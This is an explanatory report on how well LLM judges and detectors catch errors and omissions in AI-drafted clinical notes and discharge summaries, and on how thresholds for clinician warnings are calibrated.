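Fox and colleagues, who audited three commercial scribes, built notes with known errors for their August 2026 paper *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. A model listed the facts in each transcript, other models audited the list, and the team used it to repair the reference note. The repaired note then served as the clean half of each pair. The other half was the same note with a single error:

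- In 298 pairs, a fact was missing.
- In 202 pairs, a fact was added or altered.

Removing a fact completely was difficult because clinical notes repeat information. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed the team's checks, so the team also kept pairs in which some or all of the fact remained elsewhere in the note. The main test used 495 of the 500 pairs, from 112 consultations.

Fox and colleagues scored judges in two ways. The first asks whether the judge gives the flawed note a lower score than its clean twin:

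paired score = share of pairs ranked correctly + half the share of ties

One design ranked 27% of the omission pairs correctly but failed to distinguish the notes in 63%, giving both the same score. Ties count as half, so its paired score was 0.27 + 0.63/2 = 0.585, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A clinic has no clean version of a note to compare it with and needs to know whether to look at the note again, so the second measure is the judge's recall and false-alarm rate on single notes. A judge can do well on pairs and still be of little use to a clinic, because clean notes about different patients also receive different scores.

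All eight judge designs used GPT-5.4. They differed in whether the judge checked only that the transcript supports the note or also that the note is complete, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the result came from one answer or eight combined.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired score, added or altered | Paired score, omissions | Omissions flagged | False alarms |
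|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
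| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

### Added and altered statements

The general model did well on added and altered content, with paired scores of 0.79 to 0.94, which is encouraging for finding unsupported statements without a specialised detector. Asking the model to check completeness as well lowered this score in all four comparisons, most of all when it gave a single yes-or-no answer. If the model has already failed the clean note because something seems to be missing, it can't rank the flawed note below it.

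The team tested its best design on 300 MEDEC texts to see whether the result held for errors the team had not planted itself. The paired score, which measures how reliably the judge ranks a faulty text below its corrected version, fell from 0.94 to 0.83. When the judge scored texts one at a time, with the threshold set to flag 10% of the error-free texts, it caught 51.3% of the texts with errors. The judge did not have a transcript, and some of the errors it missed might have been easier to catch with one.

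Gemini 3.1 Pro, from a different developer, showed the same pattern in the two designs the team tried, with paired scores of 0.95 and 0.96 for added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions. With a 0-to-10 score, it flagged 19.9% of single notes with omissions and 2.1% of clean ones, which no GPT-5.4 design in the table achieved. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off and GPT-5.4 ran without reasoning.

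Instructions affect a judge's errors outside medicine too. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's verdicts with existing labels under several prompts. On one set of answers, the model disagreed with the labels 119 times under one prompt and 53 times under another. Nearly all of the 119 disagreements were false alarms.

### An omission leaves nothing to check

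A judge checking for unsupported statements can start from the words in the note. If the note says "aspirin allergy", the judge can search the transcript for one. But when the note omits an aspirin allergy, there are no words to start from, and a judge asked "Is anything important missing?" has to work out which of the many facts in the conversation to look for.

Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a 2025 study that found the same weakness outside medicine. Models given an original document and an edited copy were far better at finding insertions than deletions. AbsenceBench suggests that a model's attention mechanism, which links words to other relevant words, has nothing to link to where text is absent. Marking the gaps helped, but a note checker can't do that without already knowing what is missing.

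Clearer instructions made little difference. One judge's prompt said that omissions were not errors, and deleting that line did not help. Telling the judge to report omissions raised the share of omissions it flagged to 25.6%, but it also wrongly flagged 12.1% of clean notes. Prompts optimised automatically with GEPA brought no reliable gain on new consultations.

*When Rubrics Fail* suggests that a judge needs specific facts to check even when the error appears in the text. In the study, models graded pairs of correct and hallucinated medical answers against written criteria. Removing the criteria that named particular facts raised the share of difficult pairs with tied scores from 3.6% to 39%.

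### Listing the transcript's facts first

Fox and colleagues therefore split the open question into many smaller ones. One model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without access to the note. A second model removes weak or duplicate entries and grades how serious it would be to leave each one out. A judge then checks whether the note includes each remaining fact, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

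That last rule matters because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average share of facts covered, which was 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. On the held-out notes, the rule found 2.7 times as many omissions as the average did at the same false-alarm rate.

The second method is a single prompt from an early GEPA run. It tells the judge to list the facts and then check them, but GEPA had tested it without reasoning and with a short answer limit, which left no room for this. When allowed to reason, the judge scored nearly all the clean notes 10 out of 10, so the team could flag any note that scored lower. The results below use the majority of three runs.

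| | Pipeline | Single prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Critical omissions flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False alarms | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Flagged when the fact survived in full elsewhere | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |
| Paired score, added or altered content | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the clinician learns | The missing fact and its severity | Only that the score was below 10 |

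Both methods still miss most omissions, especially when the omitted fact appears elsewhere in the note, such as an examination finding that is missing from the Objective section but mentioned in the Assessment. These omissions are arguably the least harmful, since a doctor who reads the whole note can usually find the fact.

The pipeline is a poor detector of unsupported statements because it doesn't check the note against the transcript. In a small test with ten planted fabrications, it tended to score the note containing the fabrication higher than the clean one. A clinic that used it would need a separate check for unsupported statements. But even a detector that catches every unsupported statement can't certify a whole note, because it can pass every line of a note that leaves out a penicillin allergy.

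### Real scribe notes and the study's limits

The team then ran both methods on 261 notes by commercial scribes, 87 with a verified omission and 174 in which the earlier audit had found nothing wrong. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with verified omissions and 22.4% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Real notes leave out more than one fact, and the audit probably missed omissions in some of the 174, so the false-alarm figures are upper limits. Even so, the thresholds set on the constructed notes clearly did not suit these notes. After the team reset the single prompt's threshold on them, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with verified omissions and 5.2% of the others.

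The pipeline's warnings were often specific enough to be useful. It flagged 45 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of them it seemed to identify the same missing fact as the audit, although a program judged this by matching words.

Fox and colleagues designed the pipeline they recommend, and their company sells evaluation tools. A physician on the team reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight judges disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which system, and agreed with the pipeline's verdict on all ten. No clinician outside the team has checked the judges' verdicts or confirmed that the planted omissions are failures of documentation, but the team has released the pairs, prompts and verdicts for others to examine.

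The eight designs also ran without extended reasoning and with answers capped at 1,024 tokens. The team chose these limits to match what companies can afford in routine use, but these limits may make general models look weaker than they are. To check, the team tested several prompts with a larger budget on 131 of the omission pairs.

| Method | Omissions, no reasoning | Omissions, high reasoning |
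|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, support and completeness | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Same prompt with the list of facts | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Hand-written prompt with eight examples | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| GEPA's list-then-check prompt | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Pipeline without the audit step | 0.79 | Not tested |

Reasoning considerably improved the results of the plain prompt and GEPA's prompt, but barely helped the hand-written one. None of the three matched the pipeline, even when given the list of facts, so judging each fact separately seems to help in a way that more reasoning does not. With reasoning, the plain prompt did as well as GEPA's. The instruction to list facts may therefore matter less than it appears to from the table comparing the two methods, though the team did not test whether the plain prompt would also give clean notes a 10.

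More reasoning also improved the ranking of added and altered content for every prompt tested with it, although this part of the test had only 20 pairs. This is a good sign for using general models to detect unsupported statements, which they were already much better at finding than omissions.

### Several models checking together

If one model misses an error, another might catch it. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, tested three ways of organising agents into a group, with every agent in a group being a copy of the same model. In a panel, three specialists work separately and a moderator keeps only what at least two of them found. In a debate, three agents read each other's answers and revise their own over two rounds. In a hierarchy, three agents propose answers, three more improve them and another writes the final version.

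One of the three tasks was to find unsupported passages in 200 hospital discharge summaries and explain what was wrong with each passage. Clinicians wrote half the summaries and models wrote the rest, and medical experts had marked the errors. GPT-5.4-mini's best group scored an F1 of 0.497, compared with 0.415 for the model alone. The gain is useful, but the group's flags were still far from matching the experts'.

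Groups of model copies did not reliably give more accurate explanations than a single copy. Across all three tasks, Jang and colleagues compared a group with a single copy of the same model 36 times. Hallucinations in the stated reasons clearly fell in four comparisons, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and clearly rose in eight, all with other models. A false explanation could lead a clinician to dismiss a correct warning or change an accurate line in the note.

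The choice of model mattered more than the number of agents. On the discharge summaries, when every agent was a copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, 36.3% of the claims in their reasons conflicted with the source. Replacing only the final agent with GPT-5.4-mini cut this to 12.5%, about the same as when every agent was GPT-5.4-mini. On the two question-answering tasks, going from three agents to seven changed very little.

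Copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors. The panel's moderator is also supposed to discard a finding if only the pharmacist agent notices a wrong dose. Jang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, so stronger settings might give different results. They also did not study omissions. *MedGuards* (2026) compares its multi-agent system for MEDEC-style errors with older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it too leaves open whether stronger models would change the results.

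### The newest models

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are no longer the strongest general models, but no one seems to have published a test yet of how well their successors check notes. Two recent benchmarks include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but both test how models conduct consultations.

In *KlinikeBench* (2026), a model passes a case only if it makes the right diagnosis, takes every necessary clinical action and asks every essential question. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra passed 24.3%, while the older Claude Opus 5 passed 29.4%. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), which simulates online consultations, Opus 5.5 passed 21.1% overall, compared with 4.0% for Opus 5. The improvement came largely from better use of software tools, and the pass rate for clinical decisions fell from 41.7% to 33.5%.

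Checking a note is a narrower task than running a consultation, and the new models may be much better at it than these scores suggest. Anyone with access could test this by running them, with reasoning switched on, on the 495 released pairs and comparing the results with GPT-5.4's.

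## How a detector's score becomes a warning a clinician can use

A judge's score becomes a warning only if it falls on the wrong side of a threshold that someone has to choose, and that choice can matter as much as the judge. For example, Fox and colleagues' single prompt flagged far fewer real scribe notes after they reset its threshold.

Suppose a detector scores each sentence from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (supported) and gives 0.6 to the furosemide line in the note on the breathless woman. Her doctor sees a warning if the threshold is 0.7 but not if it is 0.5. He can't know from the threshold alone how many errors will get through, because that depends on the scores the detector gives to real errors, which can only be found by testing it on notes with known errors.

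### Thresholds chosen by habit

Developers often set the threshold for a warning at 0.5, the middle of the scale, or at the value that gives the best F1 on their test data. Researchers at Stanford University and Google DeepMind tested both methods for *CARE*, their safety layer for medical summaries. They wanted no more than 15% of documents to contain an unsupported sentence without a flag.

At the default threshold of 0.5, detectors exceeded that limit in five of seven combinations of detector and dataset, missing errors in 15.8% to 19.6% of documents. On chest X-ray summaries, an entailment model stayed within the limit but flagged 58% of sentences, when flagging 40% would have been enough. The same threshold can let through too many errors in one setting and produce needless warnings in another.

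Thresholds with the best F1 did even worse on SOAP notes. With AlignScore, one of the older general-purpose detectors, 49.5% of notes on ACI-Bench consultations had a missed error. F1 balances recall, the share of errors that are flagged, against precision, the share of flags that are correct. When errors are rare and the detector is weak, the threshold with the best F1 can be one that raises few flags and misses many errors.

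### Working back from a target

*CARE* starts from the share of notes with missed errors that a hospital will tolerate and finds the threshold that meets it. For SOAP notes, the researchers did this as follows:

1. Llama 3.3 70B wrote notes on 123 ACI-Bench consultations. The team randomly assigned 86 notes to calibration, the step that sets the threshold, and kept 37 for testing.
2. GPT-5, the stronger of the two checking models, labelled every sentence in the notes as supported or unsupported.
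3. GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model, compared each sentence with the transcript five times. It answered "supported", "partial" or "unsupported" each time, which counted as 1, 0.5 or 0, and the average became the sentence's score.
4. A program compared the scores with GPT-5's labels on the 86 calibration notes and chose the threshold.

After that, a clinic needs only the cheaper model, which costs about three cents a note. Any sentence that scores at or below the threshold gets a red flag.

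Step 4 uses a method called conformal risk control. For each possible threshold λ, the program works out R(λ), the share of the n calibration notes with a missed error. It then picks the smallest threshold, which gives the fewest flags, that satisfies:

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the target, 0.15. If k of the 86 calibration notes contain a missed error, the left side is (k + 1)/87. Twelve such notes give 13/87, or 14.9%, which is within the target, but thirteen give 14/87, or 16.1%, which exceeds it. So at most 12 of the calibration notes may contain a missed error.

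The extra 1 stands for the next note, which the clinician is about to read. Nobody knows yet whether it has a missed error, so the rule counts it as having one. To prove that the rule works, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, considered that note together with the calibration notes, 87 in all. If all 87 come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to be any of them. So if at most 15% of the 87 have a missed error, the chance that the new one does is at most 15%.

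The proof also requires that raising the threshold never creates a missed error, which holds here because raising it only adds flags. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this property the rule can fail almost completely.

The threshold depends on one number from each calibration note, the highest score that GPT-5-mini gave to an unsupported sentence. To catch every error in a note, the threshold must be at least that high. Since up to 12 notes are allowed to have a missed error, the program can rank the notes by this number and use the 13th highest as the threshold, which was 0.70 in one random split.

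Stricter targets need more calibration notes. With 86 notes and a target of 1%, the left side would be 1/87, or 1.1%, even if no note had a missed error, so the rule would flag every sentence. A 1% target needs at least 99 labelled notes, and probably many more to keep the number of flags reasonable.

### Flags and false alarms

*CARE* repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the ACI-Bench notes. On average, it flagged 3.7 sentences per note (13.7%) and caught 87.5% of the unsupported sentences. It missed at least one error in 12.2% of notes. AlignScore, at its best-F1 threshold, missed errors in 49.5% of notes, so without any flags at least that share would have contained a missed error.

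Most of the flags were probably false alarms. The notes averaged about 27 sentences, and GPT-5 labelled 4.4% of sentences as unsupported, which allows a rough estimate for one note:

- Unsupported sentences: 27 × 0.044 ≈ 1.2
- Correct flags: 1.2 × 0.875 ≈ 1.0
- False alarms: 3.7 − 1.0 ≈ 2.7, or about 72% of the flags

A doctor who signed 20 such notes a day would see about 74 flags, about 53 of them false alarms, and two or three notes would still contain a missed error. If only 1.47% of sentences were unsupported, as in Asgari and colleagues' study, nearly nine in ten flags would be false alarms at the same threshold. A hospital with so few errors could recalibrate the detector and flag fewer sentences.

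One of the test notes, on a 58-year-old man with heart failure, shows why false alarms are hard to avoid. *CARE* flagged six of its 33 sentences:

| Flagged sentence, shortened | Score | GPT-5's label |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule a follow-up appointment | 0.00 | Supported |
| Monitor blood pressure and report changes | 0.10 | Unsupported |
| Patient will be monitored and will report concerns | 0.10 | Supported |
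| Add carvedilol 25 mg twice daily for blood pressure | 0.50 | Supported |
| Keep avoiding salty food | 0.50 | Supported |
| Nurse will go through the medicines | 0.50 | Unsupported |

The threshold has to be at least 0.50 to catch the invented line about the nurse, but a threshold that high also flags the four supported sentences. Some of these false alarms may be labelling mistakes. GPT-5 rejected the instruction to monitor blood pressure and report changes but accepted a very similar line about monitoring the patient and reporting concerns.

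The judge's instructions also affect which sentences trigger a warning. GPT-5-mini was instructed to answer "partial" for a reasonable inference, so a sentence that it consistently treated as inference would score 0.5, below the 0.70 threshold, and the clinician would get a warning. A hospital that accepts sound clinical inference would want different instructions, so the team tried a version that allowed clinical interpretation and standard documentation wording. With that version, after recalibration, 13.2% of notes had a missed error, which was still within the limit.

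The number of flags also depends heavily on which model writes the notes. After recalibration, the system had to flag 37.8% of sentences in notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 48.3% in notes by GPT-5-mini and 62.0% in notes by GPT-5. The researchers suggest that these notes contained more sentences that the judge considered only partly supported, which could mean more errors or more clinical inference. The rate of 3.7 flags per note is a favourable result, and a hospital using a different scribe could get several times as many.

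### Older detectors with a calibrated threshold

The same rule can set a threshold for any detector that scores sentences. The table gives results for ACI-Bench notes. The last three columns show results at calibrated thresholds, and dashes mark combinations with no reported result.

| Detector | Notes with a missed error, threshold 0.5 | Best F1 | Calibrated | Sentences flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
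| GPT-5-mini | 18.3% | – | 12.2% | 13.7% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.4% | 17.4% | 88.4% |
| Entailment model | 18.8% | 28.9% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 86.9% |
| AlignScore | 19.6% | 49.5% | 14.8% | 66.3% | 85.9% |
| BERT embeddings | – | 26.1% | 11.2% | 86.0% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | – | – | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |

Calibration brought every detector near or below the limit, but it couldn't make a weak detector useful. AlignScore flagged about 18 sentences in a 27-sentence note, of which an estimated 17 were false alarms. The embedding method flagged 86.0% of sentences and caught 89.6% of the errors, hardly better than flagging the same share of sentences at random. Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model that a hospital could run on its own computers, stayed within the limit only by flagging every sentence.

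The entailment model slightly exceeded 15%, which could be chance, since the test sets had only 37 notes each.

GPT-5-mini may have done well partly because GPT-5, a model from the same family, wrote the labels. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, from another developer, had similar recall with only slightly more flags, so the family connection probably isn't the main reason GPT-5-mini outperformed the older detectors.

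The team also tried withholding whole notes instead of flagging sentences, but this rejected so many notes that few clinics would pay for the scribe. To meet the same 15% target, the system had to reject 59.3% of notes when it used each note's average score, and 83.6% when it used the score of each note's lowest-scoring sentence.

### What the guarantee covers

The 15% limit is an average over possible sets of calibration notes as well as new notes, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. A hospital would calibrate only once, on notes that might be unusual by chance. With 86 calibration notes and scores that vary smoothly, the true share of notes with a missed error would have a standard deviation of about four percentage points, so one hospital might end up at 11% and another at 19% even if both followed the rule correctly.

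The average can also hide a group of patients for whom the detector works badly. Suppose 5% of a clinic's consultations need an interpreter, and the detector misses an error in every note from those consultations. The clinic would still meet the 15% target if the detector missed an error in 10% of the other notes.

The method counts missing an invented allergy the same as missing an invented follow-up visit, and a note with five missed errors the same as a note with one. It could give more weight to dangerous errors, but the researchers had no clinically validated weights to use.

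The limit no longer applies if someone adds another filter after calibration. *CARE* also looks for omissions, by highlighting transcript sentences that seem important but missing from the note. Calibrating only the importance threshold and then hiding sentences that the note seemed to cover raised the average share of omissions missed on ACI-Bench to 36.5%. Calibrating the importance and coverage thresholds together kept it at 5.7%. A company that calibrated its warnings and later hid the ones it considered minor would take the same risk.

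The guarantee also applies only to hallucinations as GPT-5 labelled them. To check whether it held for errors that doctors recognise, two clinicians separately labelled 46 documents, including 15 ACI-Bench notes. They marked 83 hallucinated sentences, counting a sentence twice if both marked it, and the system had flagged 73 of these (88%).

The results were less reassuring on the ACI-Bench notes alone, where the flags covered 91% of the errors one clinician labelled and 81% of those the other labelled. Three of the 15 notes (20%) had a missed error by the first clinician's labels, and four (27%) did by the second's. Fifteen notes are too few to show that the true rate is above 15%, but 11 of them were also used to set the threshold.

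GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini seem to miss some of the same errors. In the ACI-Bench notes, clinicians marked 19 errors that GPT-5 had missed, and GPT-5-mini gave seven of those a perfect score of 1. Asking the model five times can reveal uncertainty, but not a mistake it makes every time. No threshold would catch those seven errors without flagging every sentence in the note.

To test how much such gaps in the labels matter, the team removed some of the error labels before calibration. With a random 20% missing, 14.7% of ACI-Bench notes had a missed error. When the missing labels were mostly for errors that GPT-5-mini had also accepted, the figure was 17.3%. A hospital could avoid relying on GPT-5 by having clinicians label the calibration notes, but 86 notes contain about 2,300 sentences, and clinicians often disagree about which ones are wrong.

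### What clinicians did with the flags

Three clinicians, all co-authors of the study, reviewed 25 documents each, some with flags and some without. They highlighted important facts missing from each summary and then edited it. The main results of the 75 reviews concern omissions:

| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or the software | 50.4% | 79.0% |
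| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The rise from 50.4% to 79.0% counts every omission the software displayed as detected, even if the clinician ignored it. The clinicians' own highlights are a better measure of what they noticed, and these rose by about ten percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.08). According to a check by GPT-5, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without flags, so the flags did not make the finished summaries more complete.

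The results for unsupported statements were weaker. Clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the hallucinated sentences with flags and 47% without them. But when they had flags, they corrected a smaller share of the flagged hallucinations (51%) than of the unflagged ones (58%), so the flags don't seem to have guided their edits. One clinician reported rewriting most of the summaries from scratch, so flags could have had little effect on that clinician's edits.

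The study used an earlier version of the software and had only three readers, too few to represent clinicians in general. It does suggest that warnings can show a reviewer more omissions without taking extra time. There is no good evidence yet that warnings make notes more accurate.

### Fatigue and over-reliance

If seven warnings in ten are false, clinicians may start dismissing them without looking. How soon that happens probably depends on how long each warning takes to check. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, only 56.5% of a model's flags on 800 routine reports were correct, but reviewing reports with AI help was faster than proofreading without it. The researchers argue that false alarms are a minor burden when a reader can dismiss them quickly. A false alarm in a SOAP note may take longer to dismiss, because the doctor has to remember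 the conversation or search the transcript.

Clinicians may also stop checking unflagged sentences. GPT-5 labelled only about one in 160 of these sentences in the ACI-Bench notes as unsupported, so a doctor who checked them all would rarely find a problem. But the doctor is still responsible for every line. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes this problem in a pilot with three physicians and 24 cases. The physicians changed only about 8% of the AI-written text but reported no significant time savings, because they still had to verify all of it.

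People can trust a system too much when it is usually right, as an experiment with mammograms shows. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Checking a note is a different task, but a clinician might similarly take a missing flag as a sign that a sentence is correct.

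We have little direct evidence about how carefully doctors read their drafts. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use AI scribes, argues that published studies don't show that clinicians can catch the errors or that they actually review the drafts. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) points out that physicians in Taylor and colleagues' pilot signed nearly 15% of notes without edits. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since the physicians had no quality concerns about most of the notes they rated.

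Careful review can remove many errors, but it takes time. The review *For the record*, which covers voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing drafts.

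### Links to the transcript

Linking each sentence in the note to the part of the transcript that supports it can make checking faster. A doctor could click on "Takes furosemide 20 mg daily", see the patient's remark about her water tablet, including the correction to the dose, and decide whether "furosemide" was a fair inference.

A link that shows the doctor the original words may help more than a written explanation, which adds more AI-written text. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that explanations don't consistently reduce over-reliance and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

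Clinicians seem to like being able to trace a summary back to its source. In a usability test reported in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, they could click on any sentence to see its source, and they described the interface as intuitive and compatible with limited time. They rated its usability highly, but that doesn't show that they caught more errors, and the researchers call for further validation.

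Links also have to show enough of the conversation. If a draft wrongly gave the woman's current dose as 40 mg and linked only to the words "forty milligrams", the error would look correct. Including the next few words in the link would reveal it.

An invented statement such as "no known drug allergies" has no passage in the transcript to link to, so the software should indicate that it found none instead of showing the nearest match. Omissions have no sentence in the note to click on, so the software has to highlight the transcript instead, as *CARE* does, and the doctor has to look at the transcript before signing.

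## Whether results on SOAP notes carry over to other documents and live clinics

BN and colleagues acknowledge that their clinical data came mainly from ACI-Bench, which may not reflect the full complexity of clinical language, and that SOAP notes were the only clinical documents they tested. Hospitals also want AI drafts of discharge summaries and progress reports. Real clinics have background noise, silent examinations and patient records. The evidence so far suggests that splitting a text into statements and checking each one carries over, but that error rates and thresholds don't.

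### From one conversation to a whole record

A discharge summary describes a patient's hospital stay for their other doctors. Its main narrative, the hospital course, draws on notes that many people wrote over days or weeks. Together, these notes are much longer than the record of one consultation. They contain repetition because staff copy earlier notes forward. Diagnoses and doses also change during the stay, so some entries can contradict others.

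The record of the breathless woman might show furosemide 40 mg until March, 20 mg from then until her consultation, and 40 mg after it. Each entry was correct when it was written. A later summary that put her on 40 mg in the week before the consultation would be wrong, even though it matched two of the three entries. A checker therefore has to find the relevant lines among hundreds and work out which applied at the time.

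### VeriFact

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a checker for this task. It works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the summary, and every earlier note in the patient's record, into short statements. These are either whole sentences or atomic facts.
2. For each statement in the summary, a search program retrieves up to 50 related facts from the record, using both shared words and similar meaning.
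3. The language model reads the statement beside those facts and labels it "supported", "not supported" (contradicted or only partly supported) or "not addressed", with a reason.

In one example, a summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for a patient's breathing tube, but according to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure and came out soon afterwards. VeriFact labelled the summary's statement "not supported". Both the tube and the shock were real, so a program that only matched medical terms would have missed the error.

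The team tested general-purpose models with no extra medical training on 100 patients from MIMIC-III, the research archive that Liu and colleagues also used. For each patient, it compared a clinician's account of the hospital stay with an LLM's. Three clinicians labelled every statement, and the majority label counted as correct. The table shows the results for the LLM's accounts. The middle column is estimated from the first, using the fact that when three clinicians split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees and two of the three clinicians match the majority.

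| Statements | Two clinicians agree | One clinician matches the majority (estimate) | VeriFact matches the majority, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic facts | 88.5% | 94% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92% | 92.7% |

The final version appeared in the journal NEJM AI in December 2025. According to Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text*, VeriFact agreed with clinicians 93.2% of the time, more than the 88.5% that clinicians managed with each other. But that comparison favours VeriFact, because it was measured against the clinicians' majority label, which is less erratic than one person's. By the estimate in the table, a single clinician does about as well as VeriFact on sentences and better on atomic facts, though the estimate slightly favours the clinicians because each one's vote helped to decide the majority.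 The 93.2% is also the best result among many settings. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) list 54 of them in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, the final release of the data.

High overall agreement is also easier to reach when most statements are correct, as they were in the LLM's accounts. When at least one clinician had labelled an atomic fact "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 34.0% of the time. If three clinicians split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, which gives 33%, so all three can rarely have chosen that label. Because the clinicians agreed so little on which statements were errors, 93.2% is a poor guide to how many errors VeriFact would catch.

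Whole sentences did better than atomic facts here, whereas BN and colleagues got better results from facts. Chung and colleagues suggest that 50 retrieved sentences contain more information than 50 atomic facts. Sentences in a record also tend to make sense alone, whereas a patient's "No" needs the question it answers. Splitting sentences into facts can also introduce mistakes. For example, the model extracted the claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes from a sentence listing several tests and several normal findings.

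VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, so it would accept a summary that repeated an old mistake. Changing how the facts presented dates and order made little difference to its results. Chung and colleagues suggest that the judge was insensitive to timing, which would be a problem with the furosemide doses. The published study covered summaries from only one LLM and one dataset, according to CAP Today's news roundup *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare*.

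VeriFact doesn't look for omissions. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) describes a check that does. Clinicians list the key facts for a patient, and several LLMs vote on whether the summary includes each one. The vote agreed with the majority of seven physicians with a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. Using a list of facts instead of an open question also helped with omissions in SOAP notes, but clinicians have to write this list.

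### CuraView

Searching for related facts one by one can miss the connections between them, such as which drug a doctor prescribed for which condition. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *CuraView*, therefore turn each patient's record into a graph, a network whose points are diagnoses, drugs, test results and dates, and whose links show how they relate. For each sentence of a discharge summary, the program retrieves the relevant part of the graph and a language model grades the evidence:

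| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Explicit support | The record contains the diagnosis |
| E2 | Indirect support | "Has diabetes", for a patient on long-term metformin |
| E3 | No support | An operation that appears nowhere in the record |
| E4 | Contradiction | Aspirin 325 mg, when the record says 81 mg |

E2 gives clinical inference a separate grade, much as Abridge's labels do for SOAP notes, so a hospital could decide whether to accept such inferences.

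Ye and colleagues used the records of 250 patients and set aside 50 patients (1,103 sentences) for testing. After training on the team's examples, a 14-billion-parameter model caught 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of its contradiction flags were correct. Its F1 was 0.831, compared with 0.639 and 0.631 for two detectors modelled on earlier methods.

However, a program created both the training and the test examples for CuraView by planting errors, such as a changed dose or a reversed negative. BN and colleagues found that success on planted errors was a poor guide to success on natural ones, and nothing in CuraView's design rules out the same problem.

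The share of correct flags would also fall if errors were rarer. If a quarter of the test sentences were wrong, CuraView's figures would imply a false-alarm rate of about 9%. In summaries where one sentence in 50 was wrong, only about 17% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

### How often hospital summaries contain errors

Early results with hospital documents were poor. Kornblith (2025) reports a study in which GPT-4 summarised 100 emergency visits to a San Francisco hospital. Of the summaries, 42% contained a hallucination, 47% left out relevant information and 10% contained an inaccuracy. Only 33% had no errors, though that was better than the 10% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Most errors were minor, with an average harm score of 0.57 out of 7.

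Both models are long out of date, so these rates are only of historical interest. Where the errors occurred may still be useful to people designing detectors. Hallucinations and inaccuracies were most common in the Plan, while omissions were concentrated in the examination findings and the account of the patient's complaint, a difference that a single score for the whole document would hide.

Clinicians make mistakes in these documents too. In a study that Ye and colleagues cite, discharge narratives written by LLMs contained an average of 2.91 errors each, compared with 1.82 in those written by physicians.

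A more recent pilot was more encouraging. For ten weeks, the 11 attending doctors on one hospital unit received AI drafts of their patients' discharge summaries by email and could use, edit or ignore them. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the summaries as safe, with rare errors. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* mentions some omissions and inaccuracies but few hallucinations.

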